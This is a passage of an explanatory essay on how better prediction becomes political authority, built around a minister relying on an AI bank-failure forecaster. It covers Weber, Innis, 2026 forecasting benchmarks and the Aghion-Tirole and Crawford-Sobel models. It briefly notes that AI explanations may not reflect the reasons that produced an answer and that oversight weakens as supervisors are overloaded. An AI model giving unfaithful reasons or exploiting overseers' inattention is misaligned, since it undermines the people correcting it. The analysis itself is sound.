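# How superior knowledge and prediction become political authority

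## Knowledge, authority and power: the terms

Political authority is the power, or the right, to make decisions that bind a community. Constitutions give it to offices such as parliaments, courts and ministers. But officeholders depend on others to tell them what is likely to happen, and the people who supply that knowledge can come to make decisions that formally belong to the officeholders. Sociologists have described this process in civil services, and historians have described it in priesthoods. Philosophers now ask about it in connection with AI systems, some of which predict better than the people they advise.

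A finance minister has one weekend to decide whether to rescue a troubled bank with public money. Her ministry runs a forecasting system that combines payment records, balance sheets and market prices. On Saturday the system estimates an 80% chance that the bank will fail within a month if the state does nothing, and on Sunday she signs the rescue. On those facts alone, nobody would say that the system decided. But suppose this is the twentieth such case, and she and her predecessors followed the forecast every time. Suppose also that the officials who used to examine banks' books have retired, and that she could not say what would have led her to refuse. Her signature still makes the rescue lawful, but it is much less clear that she chose it.

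Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and the minister has kept all of it. Real authority is effective control over the outcome, whoever holds the right (economists have a formal model of how the two can be separated). A rough test of whether she has lost real authority is whether a different output would have changed her decision. However, she can follow the output every time and still have real authority. Suppose she has set a rule that she will rescue any bank whose collapse would cost the public more than the rescue. The output then settles only a question of fact, and the rule is still hers. She has lost real authority when she can no longer tell a bad output from a good one, or when she can tell but can do nothing about it.

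### Knowing better than whom, and about what

Epistemic advantage means being markedly more accurate than others about some class of questions, whether by predicting or by combining what people already know. It is always relative to a field, a period and a rival. The system may beat the ministry's staff at forecasting which banks will run out of cash, but not at forecasting how voters will react to a rescue. If it was trained on one decade's bank failures, it may do badly in the next, when depositors move their money by telephone. It may also be more accurate than the minister but less accurate than the bank's own treasurer. Feminist standpoint theorists use the phrase differently, to mean what marginalised groups can notice and ask because of their social position, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* explains.

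Philosophers build the same relativity into the idea of an epistemic authority. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts Christoph Jäger's definition, in which a source is an epistemic authority for a person in a given domain, at a given time and for a given goal, such as gaining true beliefs. The person must correctly believe that the source can and will help her reach the goal, and the source must be able to do so because it is in a much better position than she is. Authority in this sense is relative to a particular person, while expertise, on the account Lange follows, requires meeting a threshold relative to most of the community. A second-year medical student, for example, is not an expert but can be an authority on antibiotics for her grandfather.

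Jäger's definition of epistemic authority requires both real superiority and recognition of it. For studying power, it is more useful to define an epistemic authority loosely, as a source whose word others have, or think they have, special reason to believe in some field. This definition includes a fraudulent prophet with a large following, whom Jäger's excludes even though his followers may well do as he asks.

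### Accuracy, belief, obedience and right

People who are right are not always believed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, feminist philosophers argue that prevailing practices of knowledge deny women epistemic authority. A woman may be right, and have good reasons for her view, without her listeners giving her word any special weight.

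People can also believe an expert without obeying. A smoker may believe her doctor about lung cancer and keep smoking. The minister may accept the figure of 80% and still let the bank fail, because she thinks a rescue would encourage other banks to gamble or would rather spend the money on hospitals. Even an accurate forecast only predicts the results of each option. To choose between the options, she also has to rank those results.

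The vocabulary for obedience comes largely from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) defined power as the probability that one actor in a relationship can carry out his will despite resistance, on whatever basis. He defined *Herrschaft*, which his translators rendered as "imperative control", more narrowly as the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a given content. In his sense, people obey when they act on a command because it is a command, whatever they think of its merits. They can therefore obey an order they believe to be foolish, and an adviser may have no power to give orders even if everyone believes him.

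The fact that people obey a ruler does not show that the ruler has a right to their obedience. In the book's English edition, *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), Weber recalls a Neapolitan manufacturer telling him that the Camorra, the city's criminal society, took ten lire a month and guaranteed security, whereas the state might take ten times as much and guarantee nothing. Few would conclude that the Camorra had a right to the ten lire. Weber could not settle this by his own method, because he treated legitimacy as a fact about what the governed believe and how they act on it. Whether a claim to obedience is justified is a moral question, and so is whether superior knowledge could ever justify one. "Political authority" can mean either the power to secure obedience or the right to it, so it matters each time which one a writer means.

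### Threats and salesmanship

Information can give someone power even when nobody takes his word for anything. A police chief with a file on the minister's private debts has leverage if the minister fears its publication, even if the chief has no skill at predicting bank failures or anything else that bears on the rescue. This leverage loses its force once the secret comes out, whereas authority based on knowledge grows when outsiders can see a good forecaster's predictions and compare them with events.

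Persuasion can also succeed when the persuader is wrong. A gifted advocate might move the minister towards a rescue by describing ruined pensioners, and might have moved her the other way for a different client. Weber excluded this kind of influence, including skill in discussion, from his concept of authority, and he excluded economic dominance too. In his example, a large bank that can force others into a cartel has power over them, but it has no authority until it can give them orders that they are likely to carry out simply because they are orders. He added that the transitions are gradual and that it is often impossible to draw a sharp line in concrete cases, which seems true of advisers as well. The firm that runs the forecasting system might have an excellent record and a clever sales team, and might also hint to the minister that an awkward forecast could reach the newspapers. An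 observer who sees only that she complied cannot tell which of these led her to do so. It helps to ask whether the firm would keep its influence if its forecasts were found to be poor, because if it would, that influence never depended on accuracy.

### Weber on officials and their masters

Weber thought that the modern state had already made knowledge a basis of rule. He described bureaucratic administration as fundamentally "control on the basis of knowledge", also translated as domination through knowledge. Some of this knowledge comes from technical training, and the rest comes from the facts officials learn on the job and the files that only they hold. A cabinet minister who is not a specialist normally has neither kind of knowledge, and Weber expected the permanent official to prevail over the minister in the long run.

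Weber's essay *Bureaucracy* compares the political master to a dilettante facing an expert, whether that master is a people with the power to hold referendums, a parliament, an elected president or a king. The absolute king is in some ways the weakest of them, because only his officials inform him, while a constitutional king can also listen to public criticism. When Frederick the Great issued decrees to abolish serfdom in Prussia, his officials ignored them as the passing notions of an amateur.

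Officials also widen the gap by hiding what they know. Weber granted that diplomacy and war require some concealment, but he thought officials defended the "official secret" far beyond that need because it served their power. Prussia's statistical offices generally published only what could not harm the bureaucracy's plans. The Persian shah's treasury officials even used a secret script. On Weber's account, officials also protect their power by resisting a parliament that tries to learn things through its own experts or investigations, since a badly informed parliament is weak.

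Weber argued from examples like these and did not count how often ministers lose. The example of Frederick is also weaker evidence than it first seems, because his officials may well have known the Prussian countryside better than he did, but they also had to carry out his decrees. Anyone in that position can stop an order by doing nothing, however little he knows. A forecasting system that only advises cannot stop a minister's orders this way.

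Weber himself set several limits to the thesis. Being indispensable does not confer power, or slaves would have ruled the societies that lived on their labour. A monarch can replace a troublesome official with someone hoping for promotion, most easily when officials have no private means. Private firms know their own business better than the state does, because an error in a firm's calculations can ruin it, while an error in official statistics has no consequences for the official responsible. This is why the bank's treasurer may know more than the ministry. Officials will also work for almost anyone who takes control at the top. An occupying army need only replace the highest officials, and the rest carry on. These limits suggest that expert staff can frustrate and steer a master but have little say in who the master is.

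### Innis on monopolies of knowledge

The Canadian economic historian Harold Innis was interested in how a group keeps such an advantage for centuries and then loses it. He used the term "monopoly of knowledge", rather loosely, for the hold that a group gains over what a society knows by mastering a medium that others cannot use. *The Bias of Communication* (Innis, 1949) argued that farming in ancient Egypt depended on predicting the floods of the Nile, and that the calendar that made this possible helped to establish an absolute monarchy. That calendar drifted against the seasons. Innis suggested that priests worked out a more accurate solar year around the time royal authority began to decline, after roughly 2540 BC, and power passed towards the priesthood. In Mesopotamia, where irrigation depended less on predicting time, small city states grew up instead of an absolute monarchy.

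The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Innis claimed only that the two Egyptian events "probably" coincided, his chronology dates from the 1940s, and he also attributed the change partly to the spread of papyrus in place of stone.

His argument about scripts is stronger. Cuneiform and hieroglyphic writing took long training, so literacy stayed with a special class, largely priestly, and Innis thought that this class resisted change until the empires around it broke down. Semitic peoples in contact with Egypt then devised an alphabet, and the Phoenicians perfected a version with twenty-two consonants that traders could learn. *The Bias of Communication* (Innis, 1951) describes a general pattern in which a monopoly of knowledge builds up until it upsets the balance around it, and a new medium or an armed neighbour then breaks it. In the preface, Innis concedes that he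 may have pushed the theory of monopoly too far.

Weber's officials lock the file away, while Innis's scribes had little need to hide the tablet because hardly anyone else could read it. The minister may face both obstacles with an AI system. The owner may refuse her the data and the design, and even if he hands over everything, she may still be unable to follow how the system arrived at the figure of 80%.

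### From advantage to control

These accounts suggest how an adviser could become the decider. The adviser knows more or predicts better than the people being advised, who recognize this and begin to defer. They then lose the ability to check the advice, and eventually the ability to object to it. Each step can happen without leading to the next.

The advantage may not exist, or may be in the wrong field, as when people use a system that forecasts defaults well to judge whether a rescue is fair. Recognition may never come, or may lapse. Weber observed that a charismatic leader, whom people follow because they believe he has exceptional powers, tends to lose his authority if he goes too long without success. Chinese emperors had to do public penance for droughts and floods. A forecaster with a public record runs a similar risk each time the outcome of a forecast becomes known.

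Deference means adopting another's judgement because it is theirs, without settling the question oneself. The minister can recognise that the system has the better record without deferring to it, by weighing its output alongside her staff's views. Philosophers dispute whether she would do better to let the output replace her own reasons altogether, which they call preemption. Even if she always defers, she may keep people who could catch a mistake.

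That ability can weaken, and Lange gives a reason to expect this with AI systems in particular. Human experts reveal their errors through incoherence or hesitation, and outsiders can partly reconstruct how they reasoned. AI systems, he argues, lack such clear markers of failure. This is too strong as a general claim, because language models readily write out reasons and doubts. But those reasons may not be the ones that produced the answer, so part of the worry stands. Lange's argument is also about what users can detect, and he does not test it on users. A ministry can work against the problem as Weber's parliaments tried to, by paying for its own experts.

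Contestability is the practical ability of those affected by a piece of advice to question it and have it changed. It can outlast the ability to check the advice. The shareholders of a bank that the minister has let fail may be unable to follow the forecast but still able to take her to court. Contestability can also be lost early. A law that bound the minister to the system's output would remove her power to object as soon as it took effect, even if nobody had yet asked whether the system forecast better than her staff.

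## How much better AI systems predict and summarise than people

The system gave the minister's bank an 80% chance of failing within a month. If she had not intervened and the bank had failed, that would hardly have shown that 80% was a good forecast, since a forecast of 55% would also have been on the right side of 50%. To judge a forecaster, she needs many forecasts, a rule for scoring them, and another forecaster's answers to the same questions.

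### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the forecast is a number between 0 and 1, the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score is the square of the difference, so lower is better. If the event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it does not happen, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so a wrong forecast scores worse the more confident it was. Anyone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

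Suppose that banks of a certain kind fail with probability *q*, and that a forecaster gives each of them probability *p*. Her average score will be

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term on the right is her own error, which is zero only when she reports the true probability, so she gains nothing by exaggerating or hedging. The second term is the same whatever she reports. If *q* is 80%, it is 0.16, and nobody who knows only what kind of bank it is can average less than that.

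A forecaster is well calibrated if events she gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time, but she also needs to distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. In a tournament where a third of the events happen, someone who answers 33% to every question is perfectly calibrated but gives no indication of which events to expect. The Brier score penalises this as well as poor calibration.

The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that a success rate of 85% means little unless we know how hard the questions were, since anyone can be right every time about whether the sun will rise. The same is true of a Brier score of 0.08. Comparing two forecasters' scores is informative only if they answered the same questions at about the same time.

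### Bots against professionals

Metaculus is a website where people publish probabilities for future events, and it runs regular forecasting contests between people and AI systems. When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it reported that people were still ahead. It projected that AI models would overtake its user community by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027.

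The best test so far ran from January to April 2026. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes 173 bots answering 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each and could read one another's forecasts and comments, while the bots answered in the last ninety minutes without seeing the professionals' answers. Metaculus pooled the professionals' forecasts into one, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

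It then compared the two teams with a logarithmic score. When an event happens, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probability to the Pros' probability. If the bots' probability was 60% and the Pros' was 80%, the bots score about −29. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
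|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

In mid-2025, the gap between the bots and the Pros was typically equivalent to the bots saying 65% when the Pros said 80%. By spring 2026, it was equivalent to the bots saying 79% when the Pros said 80%. If the teams were equally skilled, the Pros would still lead by at least the spring 2026 margin about a quarter of the time by chance. Metaculus adds that 99 questions are too few to establish a tie.

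Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, a better showing than the team result suggests. Pooling may have helped the bots more, because the Pros had already read each other's forecasts and had less to gain from combining them. The Pros also beat the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots' wins were often larger. The bots did better than the Pros on questions that asked for a number and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, though these samples are small.

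### The Metaculus Cups of 2026

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal public contest of about fifty questions. Metaculus (2026) calls it the site's most popular human tournament, and bots may enter but cannot win prizes. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and a bot from the startup Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten. On 5 September 2026, an AI system became the first to win the Cup, in its summer edition, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. During the contest, forecasters on Metaculus had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%.

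A Cup is weaker evidence than the match against the Pros. Luck can have a large effect over fifty questions, and when many bots enter, one may come first without being the best forecaster. Only two of the people who finished in the spring top ten were in the top ten when Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings partway through. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written in August by a forecaster who works with Preseen, describes such placings as "more like exhibition results". Even so, a year earlier the same writer had thought language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

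The Cups also show that a bot's rank depends heavily on which forecasters it is compared with. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a Metaculus review, reports that one of the site's own simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. But it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it in the bottom half of that group. An official who forecasts now and then probably has more in common with the 1,130 than with the 54. None of these contests compares the bots with the people who would otherwise advise a finance minister.

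### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who excelled in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from data series such as share prices, and the other half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. The best of them, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before. The institute thinks these questions are in some ways the better test, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. It also said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

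However, the people and the machines did not answer the same questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a forum post with figures from August, found that the superforecasters' score on market questions could fall even though none of their forecasts had changed. ForecastBench's Brier Index converts the Brier score to a scale on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026, because the newer questions were harder and the index rescales every score to the whole pool of questions. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters' mix of questions had raised their score and found almost no effect. The adjustment may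 therefore be fair, but the comparison still depends on it.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and barely updated their forecasts, although Good Judgment Project research found that teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is reasonable. The Metaculus match partly addresses it, because the Pros there could confer and the bots still did nearly as well.

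A harder problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before their forecasts on market questions are due. Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied this older price would score about 70.9 on the index. The superforecasters (75.6) and Cassi (76.6) scored higher, but three-quarters of the leaderboard entries did not. The institute's baseline models, which lack the search tools of the leading entries, scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

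Much of what these systems report may therefore be what bettors already knew. In a test that Good Judgment describes, the Financial Times asked an AI system to forecast past decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The system matched the market but did not beat it, and it cited market trackers in its explanations. This matters to the minister because there may be no market on whether her particular bank will fail, and if there is one, it may overreact in a panic. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Federal Reserve would stop raising rates, while superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts and were right.

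### Is there a ceiling?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. In the passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, they argue that some forecasting error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to that limit. In chess, by contrast, human limitations leave a machine plenty of room to do better.

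The first half of this argument must be right, because no skill can remove the *q*(1 − *q*) term in the Brier formula. But the size of that term depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose half of a hundred banks will fail and their public accounts give no clue which ones. The best forecast for each is 50%, which scores 0.25. If payment records then divide the banks into a group in which 90% fail and a group in which 10% fail, the best possible average score drops to 0.09. Some of the error that looked irreducible was therefore due to missing information. Some elections may be close to coin tosses, but nobody has measured how much of the experts' remaining error is error that no further information could remove.

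The dispute depends mainly on the second half of the claim, that trained people are already near the limit. The 2026 results do not refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect near-parity with a team of Pros, and the summer Cup involved no such team and covered far more than geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten's reading in the summer was that bots were very slightly better in finance and people very slightly better at everything else. But the bots closed the gap with the Pros by almost 19 points in under a year, and their scores do not yet show them levelling off. The claim will be false if they go on to beat teams of Pros at political questions for several seasons, and will look much stronger if they stall around parity. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) has begun a more direct test by recording forecasts of US political events from experts, the Metaculus community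 and three AI systems.

Whether AI systems beat the best human forecasters may matter less to the minister than it seems. Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections such as colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It answered 7% after five minutes, with 212 sources, for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars, but the minister has only a weekend. A system that only equals the best people would still give her much better forecasts than she could otherwise get by Sunday, at least on the kinds of question that these contests cover.

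### What nobody has measured

The contests cover a narrow range of questions, mostly ones that resolve within months. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the ForecastBench questions with known answers were disproportionately those with the shortest horizons.

There is almost no record of how accurate forecasts are over decades. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts about long-term risks such as nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. This result cannot show which group is right about the longer term, and it concerns people, not AI systems. Forecasters who agree about the long term may all be right, or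 they may have read the same sources and made the same mistake.

Unprecedented events are hard to predict for a different reason. Good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust a little, so they have no starting point for something that has never happened. Progress in AI may be an example. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. Some researchers think this is one mistake counted many times, since advances in AI tend to come together, while others suspect that the usual method fails in this field.

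For ministers, the most important gap in AI forecasting is predicting the effects of policies that no government has tried. A minister deciding whether to rescue a bank wants to know what will happen if she does and what will happen if she doesn't. Only one of these conditional forecasts can ever be checked, because her choice rules out the other. About a year before *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the blog thought that AI systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best people.

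Even a good conditional forecast can mislead a finance minister. If ministers have mostly rescued the weakest banks, rescued banks will have failed more often than other banks. A system that has learned this pattern may correctly predict that a rescued bank is likely to fail, but the minister would be wrong to conclude that rescues cause failures. Researchers at the institute are studying this problem in Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because they can reload a saved game, change one decision and watch what follows, which a finance ministry cannot do with a real bank.

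### Summarising what people have said

Officials also have to absorb what others already know, and AI systems are clearly faster at this. In 2025, an independent review of the water sector in Britain drew more than 50,000 responses. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that, according to the government, an in-house AI tool called Consult sorted the responses into themes in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. The government said that similar use across departments could save 75,000 days of manual analysis a year.

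All of these figures come from the government, which built the tool and wants to promote it. They cover speed and cost but don't include an error rate. If the 22 hours were the experts' total working time, they had about a second and a half for each response, so they cannot have read them all. They may have checked a sample, which is a sensible way to find common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If a single engineer wrote in to say that a particular dam was unsafe, a summary that sorted the letter under "concerns about infrastructure" would be accurate but would omit the warning that somebody needed to act on.

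Summaries are harder to score than forecasts. A forecast that a bank will fail can eventually be checked, but no later event will show which of 50,000 comments deserved a minister's attention. Researchers could have several people sort the same responses independently and see whether the AI tool agrees with them as often as they agree with each other. This would test whether the tool sorts like a person, but people may also miss important comments. Ruth Fox, director of the Hansard Society, a British charity that studies Parliament, told Stokel-Walker that people are still needed to check the themes and sentiment the tool produces.

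Some work on documents is much easier to verify. Stokel-Walker also describes an AI tool, built by a member of the public in Estonia, that flagged errors in legislation. One error had let online casinos avoid about €2 million a month in tax. A lawyer can check each flagged error by reading the clause. To check Consult's output, an official has to go back to the responses, which the tool was meant to save her from reading.

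### When better accuracy changes a decision

Suppose a rescue would cost €1 billion and prevent a €10 billion loss if the bank would otherwise fail. Leaving everything else aside, the rescue is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above 10%, because the expected loss is then greater than the cost. Forecasts of 25% and 30% therefore lead to the same decision, as do forecasts of 60% and 80%, even though the Brier score for 60% is four times that for 80% when the bank fails. With her threshold at 10%, the minister would have signed on Sunday even if a much worse system had advised her.

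Small differences matter near the threshold. Suppose banks like hers really fail 12% of the time. A system that predicts 8% is off by only four percentage points, which adds just 0.0016 to its average Brier score. But it would lead her to refuse the rescue and accept an expected loss of €1.2 billion to save €1 billion. If the true figure were 30% and the system predicted 25%, the error would add more to its score, 0.0025, but she would still make the right decision. She cannot tell from a league table of forecasters which system will serve her better, because the rankings ignore where her threshold lies.

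That threshold depends partly on how she ranks the possible results, and no forecasting contest tests that ranking. If the engineers who build the system set the threshold at 10% and show her only a recommendation to rescue or refuse, they have made that judgement for her.

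## How a better-informed adviser gains control of decisions

An adviser can gain control even if the minister sets the threshold herself and acts sensibly throughout. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) showed how in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, using a small model of a superior and a subordinate. They took from Weber the idea that officials can control machinery they do not own. Most of their examples are firms, but they also note that a country's president actually controls only a few of the executive's decisions.

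### The model

A principal has the right to decide, and an agent investigates and makes a proposal. Several possible projects look identical at first. The principal's favourite would bring her a benefit *B*. The agent's favourite, which may or may not be the same project, would bring him a private benefit *b*, such as an easier job or a better career. Doing nothing brings both of them zero, and some projects are bad enough that neither would choose one without knowing more about it.

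For the minister, the projects might be different ways of dealing with the troubled bank. The state could buy shares in it, guarantee its deposits or arrange its sale to a rival. Each plan has many versions, and a few of them would be ruinous. Suppose for now that her adviser is a human official who would like a version that would put his department in charge of the bank.

The principal studies the projects and has probability *E* of learning the payoffs of all of them. Otherwise she learns nothing. The agent studies them too, and his probability of learning the payoffs is *e*. Studying takes effort, and the effort required rises steeply as either of them approaches certainty. Congruence, written α, measures how well the agent's favourite project serves the principal, who gets α*B* on average if she approves it. In the simplest version, only two projects matter and each party gets either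 the full benefit or nothing, so α is the probability that the same project is best for both.

If the principal learns the payoffs, she picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. If only the agent learns them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither does, nothing happens. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B* − *g*(*E*),

where *g*(*E*) is the cost of her effort.

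She approves the agent's proposal, even though she knows it is his favourite and not hers, because approving is her best option. Approval brings her α*B* on average, refusal brings her zero, and a plan picked at random might be a disaster. The agent therefore does not have to deceive or impress her. He has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, although she could legally overrule him every time.

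This depends on an assumption that Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote. In the basic model, even a proposal that suits only the agent leaves the principal no worse off than doing nothing. If some of his possible proposals would harm her, she can refuse to sign until he proves that this one will not. Her formal authority then keeps some force, provided she can verify his proof. A minister who cannot choose between rescue plans could still insist on an audited limit to the public's losses.

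### Gaining while losing control

Suppose *B* is 1 and α is 0.8, and ignore the cost of effort. At first the minister studies hard and her adviser is mediocre, so *E* = 0.6 and *e* = 0.5. Later she hardly studies and has an excellent adviser, so *E* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.95.

| | Hard study, mediocre adviser | Little study, excellent adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Minister chooses for herself | 60% | 10% |
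| Adviser's proposal goes through | 20% | 85.5% |
| of which she would have chosen differently | 4% | 17.1% |
| Nobody finds a plan | 20% | 4.5% |
| Minister's payoff | 0.76 | 0.784 |

The adviser now controls 85.5% of decisions instead of 20%, and the minister is slightly better off. The adviser gets his way against her interests more often, but far fewer cases end without any plan, and at this level of congruence she gains more from the second change than she loses from the first.

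With less congruence, she would lose from the change. Her payoff is 0.6 + 0.2α with the mediocre adviser and 0.1 + 0.855α with the excellent one, so she breaks even when α is about 0.76. If α were 0.7, the change would lower her payoff from 0.74 to about 0.70. If the effort she saves were worth 0.1 to her, the break-even point would fall to about 0.61. Aghion and Tirole did not estimate α for any real organisation, so the model can't be used to tell whether the change would help or hurt in a given ministry.

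The minister's study and the adviser's knowledge tend to move in opposite directions. With the mediocre adviser, learning the payoffs gives her 1 instead of the 0.4 she could expect from relying on him. With the excellent adviser, it gives her 1 instead of 0.76, so the gain from study falls from 0.6 to 0.24, and a minister with other things to do will study less. The adviser's incentive changes too, because his work is wasted whenever she overrules him. Learning the payoffs is worth (1 − *E*)*b* to him, which rises from 0.4*b* to 0.9*b* when she studies less. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that a principal can sometimes get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed, because her ignorance makes her promise not to intervene credible.

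The adviser may also prefer to keep the decision-maker ignorant. Suppose he holds files that would make her study easier. If she learns the payoffs, she picks her favourite option and he gets β*b*, where *b* is what his own favourite is worth to him and β is the fraction of that value he gets from hers. If she doesn't, he can expect *eb*, where *e* is the probability that he finds the answer himself. He therefore gains from showing her the files only if β is greater than *e*. An official who finds the answer 95% of the time will share them only if her favourite is worth more than 95% as much to him as his own. This gives officials a motive for the secrecy Weber described, and the motive is stronger the more often they find the answer. In the basic model, the motive disappears if she gives him the formal right to decide, because she can then no longer overrule him.

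### What gives subordinates more real authority

An adviser most obviously gains control when the superior is overloaded. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each, so a minister with twenty troubled banks will approve more plans unexamined than a minister with one. More surprisingly, Aghion and Tirole found that the best-run organisation in their model is always somewhat overloaded. The principal wants her subordinates to believe that she will leave them alone, so that they investigate properly. They would not believe a promise, but a heavy workload convinces them that she will have little time to interfere.

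The same problem arises for anyone who supervises AI systems. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls it crucial to know how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or error. Slides from a policy talk, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), outline how machine authority could replace human oversight as one person has to judge a wider range of situations.

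Urgency works in a similar way. In this version of the model, the principal starts to investigate only when she receives the proposal, and every day she spends investigating delays the project. The less time the project has left to be useful, the sooner she stops investigating and approves it. The minister has only a weekend to decide, so she may check the adviser's arithmetic but not his assumptions. An adviser with a plan she would dislike therefore has a reason to bring it late on Sunday. Aghion and Tirole raise this possibility without modelling it fully, and add that a late proposal might make a principal suspicious and lead her to investigate more closely.

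Good measurement of the adviser's performance also increases his authority. If the minister pays him a bonus when a rescue goes well, he works harder and has more reason to propose what she wants. She then has less reason to check, so more of his proposals go through. Aghion and Tirole cite General Electric in the 1980s, where head office ran the mature businesses through strict budgets and bonuses and gave them little attention. It involved itself closely in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where results were harder to measure. A forecasting system with a published score might gain authority for the same reason, but the score would have to measure what the minister cares about, and a Brier score does not measure whether a rescue plan is good.

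A superior can also build a reputation for restraint. If she faces a long series of subordinates, she may benefit from overruling them only when a proposal would do real damage, because the others will then keep investigating. The minister might let officials choose the plan for every small bank, even when she knows of a slightly better one. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping because she understands the proposal and could reject it.

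The paper's abstract lists having several superiors as another factor, but the paper itself is less definite. If several ministries share the benefit of a good decision, each may leave it to the others to check the adviser, which helps him. But several ministries checking him can also find out more than one would. If the ministries want different things, the adviser may be able to play them off against each other, or one of them may veto his plan. If the finance minister and the central bank must both approve a rescue, the effect on the adviser's power depends on how they vote and what each wants.

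A principal who rarely overrules her agent may still be firmly in charge, because agents learn not to propose what she will reject. Counting how often she overrules the agent can therefore mislead outsiders about who has real authority. Aghion and Tirole also suggest looking at who benefits from the decisions and whom others in the organisation court. If bank lobbyists stopped visiting the minister and began visiting the firm that runs her forecasting system, that would be better evidence of who has real authority than her signature on the decisions.

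### Advice from someone with different aims

So far the adviser has proposed a plan and the minister has approved or rejected it. Often she instead asks him for a quantity, such as how much money the bank needs, and can then choose any amount. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied how much an informed adviser can tell a decision-maker when their goals differ and she cannot check what he says. Such communication is called "cheap talk" because speaking takes him no money or effort.

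Suppose the bank needs between zero and €10 billion, with every amount equally likely. The minister wants to provide exactly what it needs. The adviser knows the amount but wants her to provide €1 billion more. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the amount provided and the amount they prefer. If she believed the exact figures he gave her, he would overstate the need by €1 billion. She would start subtracting it, so he would add more, and she could soon learn nothing from his exact figures.

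He can still say credibly whether the bank needs less or more than €3 billion. She then provides the middle of the range he reports, which is €1.5 billion or €6.5 billion. If the bank needs exactly €3 billion, he would like her to provide €4 billion, which is €2.5 billion from both amounts, so he is indifferent between them. If it needs less, he prefers the lower amount, and if it needs more, he prefers the higher one, so he has no reason to lie.

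Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, derives the general rule for examples of this kind. If the adviser's bias is *d* and the cut-off points between his messages are θ₁, θ₂ and so on, then

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4*d*.

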